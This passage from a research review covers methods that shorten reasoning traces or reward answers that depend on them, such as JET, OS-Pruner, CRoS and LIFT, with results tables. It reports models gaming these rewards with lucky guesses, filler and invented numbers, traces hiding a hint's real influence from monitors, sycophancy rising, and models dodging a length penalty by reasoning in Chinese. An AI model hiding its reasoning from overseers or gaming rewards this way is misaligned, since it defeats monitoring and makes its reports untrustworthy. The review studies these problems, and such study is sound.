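The teacher could have continued any prefix in many ways. The student's loss is lowest when its answer probabilities equal the average over those continuations, so training should make its forced answers resemble the teacher's rollouts. If, for example, forced answers at the 40% cut of trace A are right 40% of the time and rollouts are right 80% of the time, training pushes forced-answer accuracy toward 80%. To reach that accuracy, the student has to do the missing calculation without writing it down, or guess its result.

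The table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy before and after training, with a separate student for each set of questions. Countdown problems require building an equation from given numbers, and Dolci is a set of hard mathematics problems.

| Thinking budget (tokens) | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Dolci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 26.3% → 63.5% | 21.2% → 25.8% | 26.0% → 35.1% | 9.3% → 11.8% |
| 512 | 83.2% → 92.1% | 45.4% → 58.0% | 60.3% → 63.2% | 11.5% → 15.5% |
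| 2,048 | 93.6% → 93.8% | 80.8% → 85.6% | 76.6% → 78.3% | 17.2% → 19.9% |
| 8,192 | 94.5% → 93.6% | 91.4% → 91.2% | 84.9% → 81.3% | 34.2% → 24.2% |
| Average tokens when right | 783 → 247 | 2,810 → 1,570 | 1,209 → 660 | 6,915 → 3,328 |

The students did better on small budgets and used 44% to 68% fewer tokens on questions they got right, although the loss has no term for length. At the largest budgets, the student lost ten points on Dolci, though Silvestri and Cetin call the differences at those budgets trivial. Part of the reduction in tokens on Dolci may occur because the student no longer solves the hardest problems, which take the longest traces. Silvestri and Cetin also chose each student's training checkpoint by its score on the same questions that the table reports, which inflates the reported scores.

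Some of the gains probably reflect better-formed answers. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, another model of about 4 billion parameters, went from 56.2% to 87.8% on MATH500 at the full budget after training only on Countdown puzzles with its own answers as targets. The original model probably often failed to finish or to present its answer properly, since training on these puzzles is unlikely to have taught it so much mathematics.

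### JET

Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Your Models Have Thought Enough* that reasoning models rarely write short traces, so length rewards have few short, successful traces to reinforce. Their method, Just-Enough Thinking (JET), makes short traces by cutting long ones.

For each question, the model writes three full responses. JET cuts each trace at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length, adds a sentence announcing that the model has enough information, and lets it answer. This gives a group of 12 responses for DAPO. A correct response of length $\ell$ gets a length reward of

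$$r_\ell = 0.05 + 1.14\,\frac{\ell_{\max}-\ell}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}}$$

where $\ell_{\min}$ and $\ell_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest correct responses in the group. Correctness adds 0.9 and proper formatting adds 0.1. Suppose a 4,000-token trace gives the wrong answer when cut to 1,000 tokens, but the right one at 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000. If these are the only correct responses in the group, the four rewards are 0.10, 2.19, 1.62 and 1.05.

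These rewards encourage risky stops. The shortest correct response earns 1.14 more than the longest correct one, which earns only 0.95 more than a wrong one. If an early stop is the shortest correct response whenever it succeeds, it needs to succeed only 46% of the time to earn more on average than a full trace that is always right. JET also trains on the added sentence, which opens "Wait, I have enough information to get the final answer", so it can make the model more likely to write this sentence in situations where stopping gives a wrong answer more often than a right one.

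The next table gives simple averages over five mathematics benchmarks. The DAPO models trained on the same questions but without a length reward or truncated copies. Laser-D is an alternative method that rewards responses for staying within a target length.

| Training | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 58.9% | 6,091 | 74.5% | 5,199 |
| DAPO | 61.1% | 4,801 | 76.0% | 4,396 |
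| Laser-D | 63.8% | 3,987 | 76.8% | 3,307 |
| JET | 63.3% | 3,462 | 75.2% | 3,956 |

JET cut the smaller model's tokens by 43% and raised its accuracy. On the larger model, Laser-D was more accurate than JET and used fewer tokens on every benchmark except the easy GSM8K, though Han and colleagues tested published Laser-D models whose training differed in other ways. When they removed JET's length reward but kept the truncated copies, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 5,084 tokens, slightly more than after ordinary DAPO. Including successful short traces in training was therefore not enough to shorten the model's own traces.

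### The stopping problem

JET's reward for brevity depends on which other responses happen to be in the group. A fixed price per token makes the trade-off explicit. If $A(s)$ is the chance that a forced answer from prefix $s$ is right, $L(s)$ is the prefix's length and $\lambda$ is the cost of a token, then stopping at $s$ is worth

$$A(s) - \lambda L(s)$$

Suppose traces A and B are each 5,000 tokens long, and the penalty is 0.00012 per token, or 0.12 per fifth of a trace. The table shows the value of stopping at each cut.

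| Share of trace kept | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.34 | **0.42** | 0.40 |
| Trace B | **0.90** | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

Trace A should stop at 80% and trace B before it begins. The first fifth of trace A costs more than it gains, so a rule that looked only one step ahead would stop immediately and get 0.10 instead of 0.42. The correct rule compares stopping now with the best that could follow:

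$$V(s) = \max\Big\{A(s),\ \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') - \lambda\,(L(s')-L(s))\big]\Big\}$$

Here $s'$ is the prefix after one more step, and $V$ subtracts a penalty only for tokens still to come. The solution works backward from the end. At 80% of trace A, stopping is worth 0.9 and continuing is worth 1.0 − 0.12 = 0.88, so the model should stop. At 60%, stopping is worth 0.7 and continuing is worth 0.9 − 0.12 = 0.78, so it should continue.

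This calculation assumes the whole curve is known in advance. In practice, a stopping rule has only the prefix and must predict the rest. Many earlier methods avoid this prediction by stopping once estimated accuracy passes a fixed threshold. A threshold of 0.9 happens to work for both traces, but it fails on a question where forced answers stay at 0.1 throughout. The rule would never stop early on that question, so it would incur the full 0.60 penalty and score −0.50, whereas stopping immediately would score 0.10. Trace A also starts at 0.1, so no accuracy threshold can distinguish it from this question at the outset. *OS-Pruner* includes a proof that the value of the best possible policy can exceed that of the best threshold rule by an arbitrarily large factor.

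### OS-Pruner

*OS-Pruner* learns the stopping rule from data and leaves the reasoning model unchanged. The researchers generated traces for about 40,000 mathematics problems, forced an answer after every paragraph, and graded all of them. They then trained a small policy that reads the model's internal state at the end of each paragraph and outputs a probability of stopping. The policy consists of one new linear layer and retrained copies of the model's last two layers. If $\pi_i$ is its probability of stopping after paragraph $i$ and $r_i$ is the value of stopping there, the expected reward for a trace is

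$$R = \sum_i \Big[\prod_{j<i}(1-\pi_j)\Big]\,\pi_i\,r_i$$

Because the reasoning model never changes, the researchers could compute every $r_i$ once and reuse it. Training with a low token penalty from the start produced a policy that almost never stopped, so they began with a high penalty and lowered it gradually.

Results for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 show how much the length penalty matters. Each entry gives accuracy and the average number of reasoning tokens.

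| Price per token | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 88.7%, 1,219 | 77.4%, 3,377 | 48.0%, 9,873 |
| 0 | 88.3%, 658 | 81.3%, 2,114 | 47.1%, 9,190 |
| 0.00001 | 88.3%, 563 | 81.0%, 1,887 | 45.7%, 8,561 |
| 0.0001 | 87.8%, 480 | 78.1%, 1,325 | 33.0%, 3,516 |

The policy saved about half the tokens on easy problems with almost no loss of accuracy, and when the token penalty was low, it let the model reason nearly to the end on AIME. The paper's main comparison uses the best penalty for each benchmark, which a user facing a mixture of questions could not do. With penalties chosen this way, the policy beat a correctness classifier with the same architecture on this model, averaging 71.1% accuracy with 3,671 tokens, compared with 70.8% with 4,272. On gpt-oss-20b, which writes much less, it did about as well as FlashThink, an earlier method in which a second language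 model judges whether the reasoning is complete.

The apparent gain on MATH500 comes from the way the answers were forced. The 7-billion-parameter model often does its last calculation in the answer section, and the answer box prevented that. When the model could answer freely, stopping early with the zero-price policy lowered accuracy from 91.8% to 88.5%.

### Thinking budgets in released models

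Some developers train on truncated traces so that users can limit how long a model thinks. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), NVIDIA fine-tuned its model on examples whose traces were cut off after 1,000 to 2,000 tokens but kept the original final answer. When a user's budget runs out, the software closes the thinking section at the next line break, or forces it closed within 500 tokens if none appears.

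Before this training, when the model had a short budget, it made up for it by writing more in its answer, and it often closed its thinking a second time. Both problems disappeared afterwards. NVIDIA kept the technique in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), truncating 3% of reasoning traces to various lengths. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes budget control as a feature of the whole model family.

The training target resembles Silvestri and Cetin's, because the answer comes from a complete trace but the model is given only part of that trace. If the original answer contains a worked solution, the model learns to present that solution after reasoning that did not reach it, and nothing in the training example marks the answer as provisional.

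The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes an attempt to make a model stop thinking at 20,000 tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning on truncated traces had the opposite effect, raising the share of overlong responses on GPQA Diamond from 18.2% to 49.6%. The developers then trained only on the markers that end the thinking and the response, so that the model would learn to stop without learning to imitate 20,000 tokens of unfinished reasoning.

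A budget can improve accuracy if the model would otherwise get stuck. In *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), a 13,000-token budget raised accuracy on VideoMME, a test of video understanding, from 67.5% to 70.3%, perhaps because it ended repetitive loops. But no single budget works everywhere. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) tested limits from 0 to 28,000 tokens on several models, and OpenReason-7B had its best average result with no thinking.

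### What a learned stop claims

A learned stop suggests that further reasoning would not improve the answer enough to justify the extra computation, whereas a stop imposed by a counter gives no information about the model's progress. The answer can still be wrong after a learned stop. On the question where accuracy stays at 0.1, the correct policy is to stop immediately and give an answer that is probably wrong.

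Researchers can test the claim by sampling rollouts that continue from the stopping point, subtracting forced-answer accuracy from rollout value, and comparing the difference with the penalty for the extra tokens. On AIME, with a penalty of 0.0001 per token, continuing to the end would have raised accuracy from 33% to 48% but used about 6,360 more tokens, for a total penalty of 0.64. This exceeds the 0.15 gain in accuracy, so the stops were justified at that penalty.

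With no penalty for further reasoning, the policy's decision to stop amounts to a prediction that more reasoning will not help. With forced answers, continuing to the end would have added 0.4 points on GSM8K and 0.9 on AIME for the 7-billion-parameter model, and 0.2 and 1.5 points for gpt-oss-20b. The prediction was therefore nearly correct on average, which is good evidence that the model's internal state contains usable information about its progress. But the averages could hide groups of questions on which the policy regularly stops too soon. Also, a separate policy read the reasoning model's internal state, and the model itself did not learn to report anything.

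JET and ThinkPrune train the reasoning model itself to stop. Their published results give accuracy and length, which show whether the model's stopping behavior works well overall but not whether it stops at the right point on a given question. To check that, a researcher would have to reopen the thinking section after the model closes it and see whether the answer improves.

### Where the missing text went

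Shortening a trace may remove only text written after the model had decided on its answer. In one of Hou and colleagues' examples, a model spent 453 tokens interpreting a simple question and 991 tokens checking its answer before training. After training, it spent 166 and 324 tokens on these stages and got the problem right. *OS-Pruner* probably removes some such text too, but with a penalty of 0.0001 it also cut reasoning that the model still needed, as the fall in AIME accuracy shows.

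Alternatively, the work may have moved elsewhere. Some of it moves into the answer, where a reader can still check it. When *OS-Pruner* cut the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME reasoning from 9,874 tokens to 3,601 and let it answer freely, its answers grew from 366 tokens to 5,220. Accuracy fell by only 2.2 points, and total tokens fell by 14%. NVIDIA's truncation training prevents the work from moving into the answer, so the model must either skip it or do it internally.

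Self-distillation gives the model the most direct incentive to reason internally instead of in writing. On Countdown with a 32-token budget, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 11.7% to 27.2%, and 32 tokens leave little room for a written search. Better-formed answers could explain part of the rise. Exchanging prefixes between the original model and the trained student would help separate the explanations. If the student did better than the original model when both continued from the original's prefixes, it would be reasoning more internally or guessing better. If the original model did as well as the student when both continued from the student's prefixes, the student's text would have become more informative. Silvestri and Cetin report accuracy only for students continuing from their own text.

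Neither they nor Han and colleagues measured faithfulness. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, did so for ThinkPrune and two other methods. One of these, L1, states a token target in the prompt and penalizes departures from it, and the other rewards responses for being shorter than the rest of their group. Their faithfulness test checks whether a trace helps other language models predict the model's answer to a similar question. If predictions are right with probability $a_{\text{no}}$ without the trace and $a_{\text{cot}}$ with it, the score is

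$$\frac{a_{\text{cot}} - a_{\text{no}}}{1 - a_{\text{no}}}$$

For Olmo3-7B, predictors were right 64.2% of the time without the trace and 77.9% with it, which gives a score of 38%. L1 training shortened the traces by about 70% and roughly halved the score. Scores fell significantly in 11 of 15 combinations of model and training method. ThinkPrune did the least harm. It shortened traces by 42% on Qwen3-8B and 29% on Olmo3-7B without lowering the score, though the score fell by 3.5 points on Qwen3-4B.

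In 8 of the 11 cases, more than half of the decline came from models answering less consistently, which no explanation could make up for. The original Olmo3-7B, for example, predicted diabetes almost entirely from a patient's glucose level. After L1 training, it still named glucose in its traces as the main factor, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably. The traces were therefore much less useful for predicting its answers, and the score on that task fell from 77% to 12%.

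Lewis-Lim and colleagues also planted misleading hints in medical questions, such as a statement that most colleagues favor a certain wrong option. Most of the trained models revealed the hint's influence about as often as before, except those trained with L1 at its tightest target, 512 tokens. After that training, a monitor judged that the trace made no use of the hint in 40% of Qwen3-8B's responses that gave the hinted answer, up from 6% before. The hint still swayed the model's answers at least as much as before, so the shorter traces omitted a real influence. Sycophancy, where a model adjusts its answer to suit the user's views, remained easy to detect even in traces up to 70% shorter.

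None of these experiments tested whether people found the shortened traces easier to follow. One earlier result cited by Lewis-Lim and colleagues suggests that pressure to shorten traces can make them harder to read. When MacDermott and colleagues (2025) penalized traces by word count, some models learned to avoid the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. The penalty had no consistent effect on how well a monitor could detect misbehavior.

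## Rewards for reasoning that the answer depends on

Methods that shorten traces teach a model to rely less on written reasoning. Other methods train it to rely more on that reasoning, by cutting or altering a trace and rewarding the model if its answer changes. The theory is that a reader can learn more about where an answer came from if the answer depends on the trace. Three studies from 2026 tested such rewards, and their results conflict. Two report better reasoning with no loss of accuracy. The third found that truncation rewards produced short, uninformative traces in which the model rarely acknowledged the influence of a planted hint.

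### Early answers and flawed reasoning

Gai and colleagues call a trace prematurely confident if answers forced near its start already match the model's final answer. To find out whether such traces contain worse reasoning, they cut traces from two 32-billion-parameter models at eleven evenly spaced points and forced an answer at each. They computed the Spearman rank correlation between position in the trace and agreement with the final answer, and classed traces with a correlation below 0.4 as premature and the rest as progressive. They used another model, o3-mini, to split each trace into single statements and flag those that misread the question, contradicted earlier statements or lacked support.

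| Questions | Flaws per premature trace | Flaws per progressive trace |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| MuSR (long stories, such as murder mysteries) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

The difference is large for CSQA and small for GPQA and MuSR, and on MuSR it changed direction at some other thresholds. Among CSQA traces with right answers, 10.0% of the premature ones contained a flaw, compared with 4.8% of the progressive ones, so wrong answers don't explain the CSQA result. In one CSQA question, the model had to choose what committing murder could prevent someone from doing. It reasoned that murder would probably cause a person to go to jail, not prevent it, and then chose "go to jail". An answer fixed in advance would produce this kind of mismatch. But the two groups of traces come from different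 questions, so some feature of the questions could also produce both the early answers and the flaws.

A rank correlation ignores the size of a rise. At the six cuts of the running example, trace B has a correlation of 0.65, so it would count as progressive even though its forced answers were right 90% of the time from the start. Gai and colleagues therefore regrouped the traces by the weighted sum they later used for training. The two methods agreed on more than 87% of traces, and the difference in flaws remained.

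### Progressive confidence shaping

For training, Gai and colleagues weight the accuracies at six cuts, $c_0$ to $c_5$, by 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5, and subtract the sum, times a coefficient $\eta$, from the GRPO advantage. A lower sum is therefore better. For trace A it is

$$0.05 + 0.06 + 0.04 - 0.07 - 0.27 - 0.50 = -0.69$$

compared with −0.05 for trace B. Rearranging the terms shows what the method rewards:

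$$\tilde A_i = A_i + \eta\,\big[\,0.5\,(c_5-c_0) + 0.3\,(c_4-c_1) + 0.1\,(c_3-c_2)\,\big]$$

Each bracketed difference compares accuracy late in the trace with accuracy early in it.

The largest gain came on a hard version of Countdown, with four numbers up to 30 and targets up to 100. Qwen2.5-3B was right 19.1% of the time after ordinary GRPO and 61.1% after shaping. On an easier version, accuracy rose only from 79.2% to 81.4%. Three Qwen3 models gained between 2.9 and 5.8 points on science questions, and a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model went from 32.2% to 35.1% on hard competition problems. With 64 attempts per problem, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 13 of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME instead of 11.

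On hard Countdown, the share of traces with at least one flaw also fell, from 93.5% to 45.5%. Much of this fall follows from the higher accuracy, because the checking program flags every wrong final equation as a flaw. Among traces with correct answers, the share fell from 23.5% to 9.2%.

Gai and colleagues have an explanation for the large gain on hard problems. They say that early in training the model seldom works gradually toward an answer on these problems, so an outcome reward has few such traces to reinforce. Shaping also gives partial credit to wrong responses. A response with a wrong final answer still gets some reward if the answers forced 80% of the way through its trace are right. This could help when every response in a group is wrong and GRPO alone gives no signal.

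To separate these effects, they applied shaping only to correct responses. Accuracy was still 24 points higher than with ordinary GRPO, and they conclude that penalizing early confidence is enough to produce a substantial gain. However, nearly every correct response to a hard problem starts with low accuracy and ends with high accuracy, so shaping raises the advantage of almost all of them. The gain could therefore come from either the penalty for early confidence or an extra bonus for being correct.

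The bonus is also puzzlingly small. The bracketed expression cannot exceed 0.9, and the appendix gives a coefficient of 0.01 for hard Countdown, so shaping could change an advantage by at most 0.009. In a group of eight responses, some right and some wrong, a right response has a GRPO advantage between about 0.4 and 2.6. The paper also gives two figures for the accuracy of ordinary GRPO on this task, 19.1% in the results and about 30% in the appendix, and it doesn't report repeated runs. Chance differences between training runs may therefore account for some of the 42-point gain. In *Why2Speak* (2026), which trained models that can decline to act, three runs with the same accuracy reward differed more from one another than runs with different rewards did.

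The average weighted sum on hard Countdown fell from −0.018 to −0.298, which Gai and colleagues interpret as less premature confidence. But a trace that is wrong at every cut has a sum of 0, slightly worse than trace B's. For a model that is right only 19% of the time, a sum near zero mostly reflects wrong answers.

They also tested whether shaping made traces more open about misleading hints. The share of traces that mentioned the hint rose from 15.2% to 22.2% on AIME problems and from 5.4% to 8.2% on GSM-Hard, a harder version of GSM8K. A program searched for phrases such as "the hint" or references to a professor. It counted any mention, even in traces that rejected the hint, so this is a looser measure than hint acknowledgement.

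### Causal importance and sufficiency

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, asked whether outcome training makes a model's answers depend on its traces. Their first measure, causal importance of reasoning, uses the probability of the model's own answer. If $p_k$ is that probability after the first $k$ tokens of the trace and $p_T$ is the probability after all $T$ tokens, then

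$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\ \|\ \text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

Each Bernoulli distribution describes whether the model gives this answer or another one. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and increases as they become more different. Measured in bits at the five cuts before the end, trace A scores 0.40 and trace B scores 0.05. The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so a trace that moves gradually toward a wrong answer can score as well as trace A.

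Sufficiency of reasoning measures whether a reader could get the answer from the trace alone. The researchers delete the stated answer and ask GPT-4o-mini to follow the trace to an answer, once with the question and once without it. The score is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. Neither answer has to match the model's own. A trace with missing steps can also score 1, so a high score is weaker evidence that a trace is complete than a low score is that it is vague.

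Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that a program generates and grades. With an outcome reward alone, causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On some tasks, the trace shrank to a general plan or a restatement of the question. On one number-placement puzzle, Llama-3.2-3B's trace became "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the prompt.

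Accuracy could improve on such tasks because the model didn't need the trace. Yu and colleagues also trained the model to answer without reasoning. This version was about five points more accurate than the reasoning model on tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, and 18 points less accurate on the others. A low causal importance score can therefore mean that the task needs little written reasoning, or that the trace is unfaithful.

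Outcome training had a different effect on the hardest problems in MATH. Causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51, sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42, and accuracy from 11% to 56%. But these measures can miss invalid reasoning, because an invalid argument can still lead both the model and a reader to the right answer. In a sample trace from this run, the question asks for the area where $y \ge |x|$ and $y \le 3 - |x|$, which is a square of area 4.5. The trained model describes a triangle with two corners outside the region, but still calculates an area of 4.5.

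For eight tasks on which both measures had collapsed, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples of good reasoning from o3-mini before reinforcement learning, without training it on the answers. With 64 examples, causal importance ended near 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency near 0.65 instead of below 0.1. This supports Gai and colleagues' view that outcome training cannot reinforce useful reasoning if the model rarely writes any.

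Yu and colleagues then added one of the two measures to the outcome reward. Rewarding either measure generally raised both, while accuracy was about the same as with outcome training alone. Three further runs with the causal importance reward gave similar accuracy. Traces contained more concrete steps and calculations, but their vocabulary was less varied than after fine-tuning on o3-mini's traces. The researchers worried that a model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its trace, so they also used a stricter test that deletes paraphrases of the question, and scores on that test rose too.

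Some of the sample traces are less encouraging. In one task, the model must find the smallest number of swaps needed to make a string of 0s and 1s alternate. After training with the causal importance reward, it named a general method, wrote two long lists of apparently invented numbers, and answered 557. Given only an early part of this trace, the model would have almost no chance of answering 557, so the trace would score well on causal importance.

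### Truncation rewards on Gemma

*CRoS* tested causal importance and a second truncation reward, called early answering, on Google's Gemma-3-4B. Early answering cuts the reasoning after 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its steps and makes the model answer at each cut. The reward is the share of these answers that differ from the final one. Trace A would earn 0.54 on average and trace B 0.10. The researchers added each reward to the outcome reward only when the response was correct.

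They trained the models on two types of puzzle. In Survo, the solver fills in a grid so that rows and columns have given sums, and in AIW, the solver answers questions about relationships among siblings, friends and colleagues. They tested the models on new examples of both and on five other logic and game tasks. For the hint test, they planted hints toward wrong answers, such as a professor's opinion, and kept only cases where the hint changed the model's answer from the right one to the hinted one. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether the trace acknowledged the hint's influence. The last row of the table shows the paper's own reward, which involves shuffling the steps.

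| Training | Average tokens | Accuracy, trained puzzles | Accuracy, other tasks | Hint acknowledgement | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,331 | 2.0% | 37.0% | 20.2% | 10.6% |
| Outcome reward | 1,890 | 34.5% | 41.8% | 18.8% | 13.9% |
| With early answering | 350 | 33.0% | 34.2% | 4.8% | 15.4% |
| With causal importance | 316 | 32.5% | 34.2% | 10.7% | 19.1% |
| With shuffled steps | 1,762 | 34.5% | 46.8% | 34.0% | 21.8% |

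Both truncation rewards produced traces less than a fifth as long as those from the outcome reward. On the other tasks, the truncation rewards left the model less accurate than it was before any training. A judge model rated 41% of steps as informative after early answering training and 31% after causal importance training, compared with 52% after outcome training. Only 27% and 30% of the traces, respectively, explicitly derived the final answer, which fits the paper's explanation that the model had learned to keep its answers close to guesses.

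Shorter traces may also explain part of the drop in hint acknowledgement, since they leave less room to mention a hint. With early answering, acknowledgement fell to zero for hints hidden in the question's metadata and to below 1% for hints presented as the user's opinion.

The loss of accuracy depended on the training puzzles. When the researchers trained on Survo alone, the model with the causal importance reward was right on 43.4% of the other tasks, compared with 39.2% for the outcome reward and 29.0% for early answering. When they trained on five game tasks, all three models scored between 39% and 41%.

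The researchers also tried to repair the original models by adding the sufficiency reward. With it, the causal importance model wrote 1,376 tokens on average instead of 316, and its accuracy on the other tasks rose to 38.2%. That was still below the 41.8% reached with the outcome reward, so the shorter reasoning was probably not the only problem.

### Shuffling the steps

The alternative in *CRoS* keeps every step and changes only the order. A frozen copy of the original model reads the question and the trace $s$, and the researchers record $\ell(s)$, the average log-probability it gives to each token of the final answer. They repeat this with $M$ shuffled versions of the trace, $\tilde{s}^{(1)}, \ldots, \tilde{s}^{(M)}$, and compute

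$$F = \ell(s) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell(\tilde{s}^{(j)})$$

A high score means the answer becomes much less likely when the steps are out of order. The experiments used two shuffles per trace and skipped traces with fewer than four steps. Within each group, the researchers ranked the right responses by $F$, assigned them evenly spaced values from −1 to 1, and multiplied these by 0.3. A right response therefore always earns more than a wrong one with the same formatting.

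Traces stayed long under this reward, and 74% of them explicitly derived the answer. The gain in accuracy is less certain than the table suggests, because the main test used 100 questions per task. With 500 per task, the shuffling reward's lead over the outcome reward shrank from 5.0 points to 1.3, while the truncation rewards remained 8 to 9 points behind.

Ranking was essential. With raw scores and a weight of 1.0, the shuffling reward averaged 34.5% over five difficulty levels, below the outcome reward's 38.0%. Ranking also raised the causal importance reward's average from 30.2% to 34.0%. How the trace was altered also mattered, since shuffling averaged 41.3% and causal importance 34.1% when both rewards used ranking and a weight of 0.3.

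Sensitivity to order is still an imperfect sign that a model uses its reasoning. If a model checks four options separately and uses all four results, the order of the checks should hardly matter. A model could also raise $F$ by writing steps that are confusing out of order, for instance by referring to "the previous result" instead of repeating a number. The paper doesn't test for this.

The method's main appeal is that the trained model acknowledged a larger share of the hints that swayed it. Acknowledgement rose to 34.0%, and a stricter count that required an explicit mention of the hint's source or the provided answer gave 26.0%, compared with 12.1% before training. But hints also swayed the model more often, as the sycophancy column shows. Multiplying each sycophancy rate by the share of swayed cases without acknowledgement gives a rough estimate of how often a hint silently changed the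 answer. This was about 8.5% before training, 11.3% after outcome training and 14.4% after training with shuffled steps, so a user would probably encounter more silent influence than before.

The model also became less likely to decline questions it couldn't answer. On the Impossible Test, a set of questions with no known solution, refusals fell from 11.3% before training to 7.6% with the outcome reward and 4.0% with shuffling. The researchers suggest that a model that relies more on its trace also relies on whatever enters the trace, including a hint or an invented answer, and that this may be unavoidable.

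Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, found a pattern similar to the training result in existing models. They scored 11 models by how much individual sentences of a trace mattered to the answer. Models with higher scores tended to be more sycophantic, with a correlation of 0.53, but with so few models this could be chance (p = 0.09).

### Why the results conflict

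The three studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Gai and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | *CRoS* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, up to 8B | Mainly Qwen2.5-3B | Mainly Gemma-3-4B |
| Training tasks | Countdown, science, mathematics | ReasoningGym puzzles | Mainly Survo and AIW |
| Reference answer | Correct answer | Model's own answer | Model's own answer, right responses only |
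| Who answers the probe | Model in training | Model in training | Model in training for truncation, frozen copy for shuffling |
| Accuracy tests | Questions similar to the training set | Same tasks as training | Trained puzzles and five other tasks |
| Hint test | Any mention, found by matching phrases | None | Acknowledged influence, judged by a model |

Much of the disagreement about accuracy comes from testing on different tasks. Yu and colleagues found that a causal importance reward preserved accuracy on the tasks they trained on. In *CRoS*, the same reward reduced accuracy by only two points on the trained puzzles but by much more on other tasks, which Yu and colleagues did not test. A model may learn shortcuts that work on familiar puzzles but fail elsewhere, and a test on familiar puzzles won't detect them.

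The disagreement about the traces is harder to explain. Yu and colleagues found that the causal importance reward added concrete steps, while *CRoS* found that it removed informative ones. The length of the models' traces at the start may have mattered. Outcome training had often reduced Qwen's traces to a sentence or two, so cutting them had little effect on the answer. Qwen had to write something useful, or at least unpredictable, to earn the reward. Gemma wrote over 1,300 tokens before training and could raise its score by leaving useful text out. Neither study tested whether the starting length determines how the reward changes the traces.

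A model can earn a reward for a difference between early and late answers by improving the late text or by weakening the early text. To see which rewards favor weakening the early text, suppose a third trace, C, contains nothing useful until its last line, which is a guess that happens to be right. Its forced answers are right 20% of the time at every cut before the end and always right when the full trace is kept.

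| | Early answering | Causal importance | Progressive confidence shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Trace B | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Trace C | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.40 |

Both truncation rewards give the lucky guess more credit than the gradual solution. Shaping gives the gradual solution more credit because it rewards right answers at 60% and 80% of the trace, where the lucky guess (C) has none. A guess is right only one time in five here, so the outcome reward still favors solving the problem when the model can. But when the right responses to a question include both derivations and lucky guesses, a truncation reward favors the guesses.

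This explanation fits the short traces and missing derivations in *CRoS*. It also means the choice of reference answer can't be the whole explanation. Only right responses earned the truncation rewards in *CRoS*, and in those responses the model's own answer is the correct one. But even among right responses, shaping alone rewards the model for having the answer well before the end.

Shaping also has a loophole. The model has to write text that leads to the answer, but it can get a higher score by delaying that text. For example, a trace that has filler in its first half and then solves the problem might have accuracies of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 1, 1 and 1, which would give it a shaping score of 0.72, slightly above trace A's. Gai and colleagues report fewer flaws after shaping, which is evidence against widespread nonsense, but they don't report trace lengths or how much of each trace is filler.

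The reference answer does matter when responses are wrong. Yu and colleagues gave the causal importance reward to wrong responses too, and added it before GRPO normalized the rewards. If every response in a group is wrong, causal importance may be the only difference between their rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation turns even tiny differences into full-sized advantages. Training then favors whichever wrong answer was hardest to predict from the early text. This incentive could have produced the trace that ended in 557. Gai and colleagues add their bonus after normalization, so it keeps its original size.

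A model that answers its own probes can raise a difference reward by becoming worse at answering from partial text, even if its traces don't change. Having a frozen copy of the model answer the probes prevents this. *Drop the Act* also uses a frozen copy, which reads each trace. A fixed probe on the copy's activations checks for signs that the answer was already available, and its output controls the reward.

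*CRoS* tested ranking, reward weight and the choice of training puzzles separately, all on Gemma. No experiment has isolated the effect of rewarding late correctness, adding the bonus after normalization, or using a frozen copy for truncation. No one has compared shaping and causal importance by training the same model on the same tasks, so differences between Qwen and Gemma could still explain some of the conflict. The hint results don't resolve the conflict either, because Gai and colleagues' 22.2% includes models that rejected the hint, while the 34.0% in *CRoS* covers only models that followed it.

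### LIFT and truncation as a separate check

Truncation can also serve as a test of a model trained in some other way. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, replace one step of a trace with an irrelevant fact from a similar subject, reworded to match the style of the original. The model then continues from the altered step. The score is the drop in the log-probability of the original answer:

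$$s_i = \log p(a \mid q, r) - \log p(a \mid q, r^{(i)})$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a$ the original answer, $r$ the original trace, and $r^{(i)}$ the trace with step $i$ replaced and the later steps rewritten. Swaroop and colleagues keep traces with scores between 0.5 and 8, because lower scores usually mean the model ignored the change and higher ones usually mean the text became incoherent. They fine-tune the model on the text after the replaced step and give higher-scoring traces more weight. They give the irrelevant fact itself no weight, so the model doesn't learn to write such facts.

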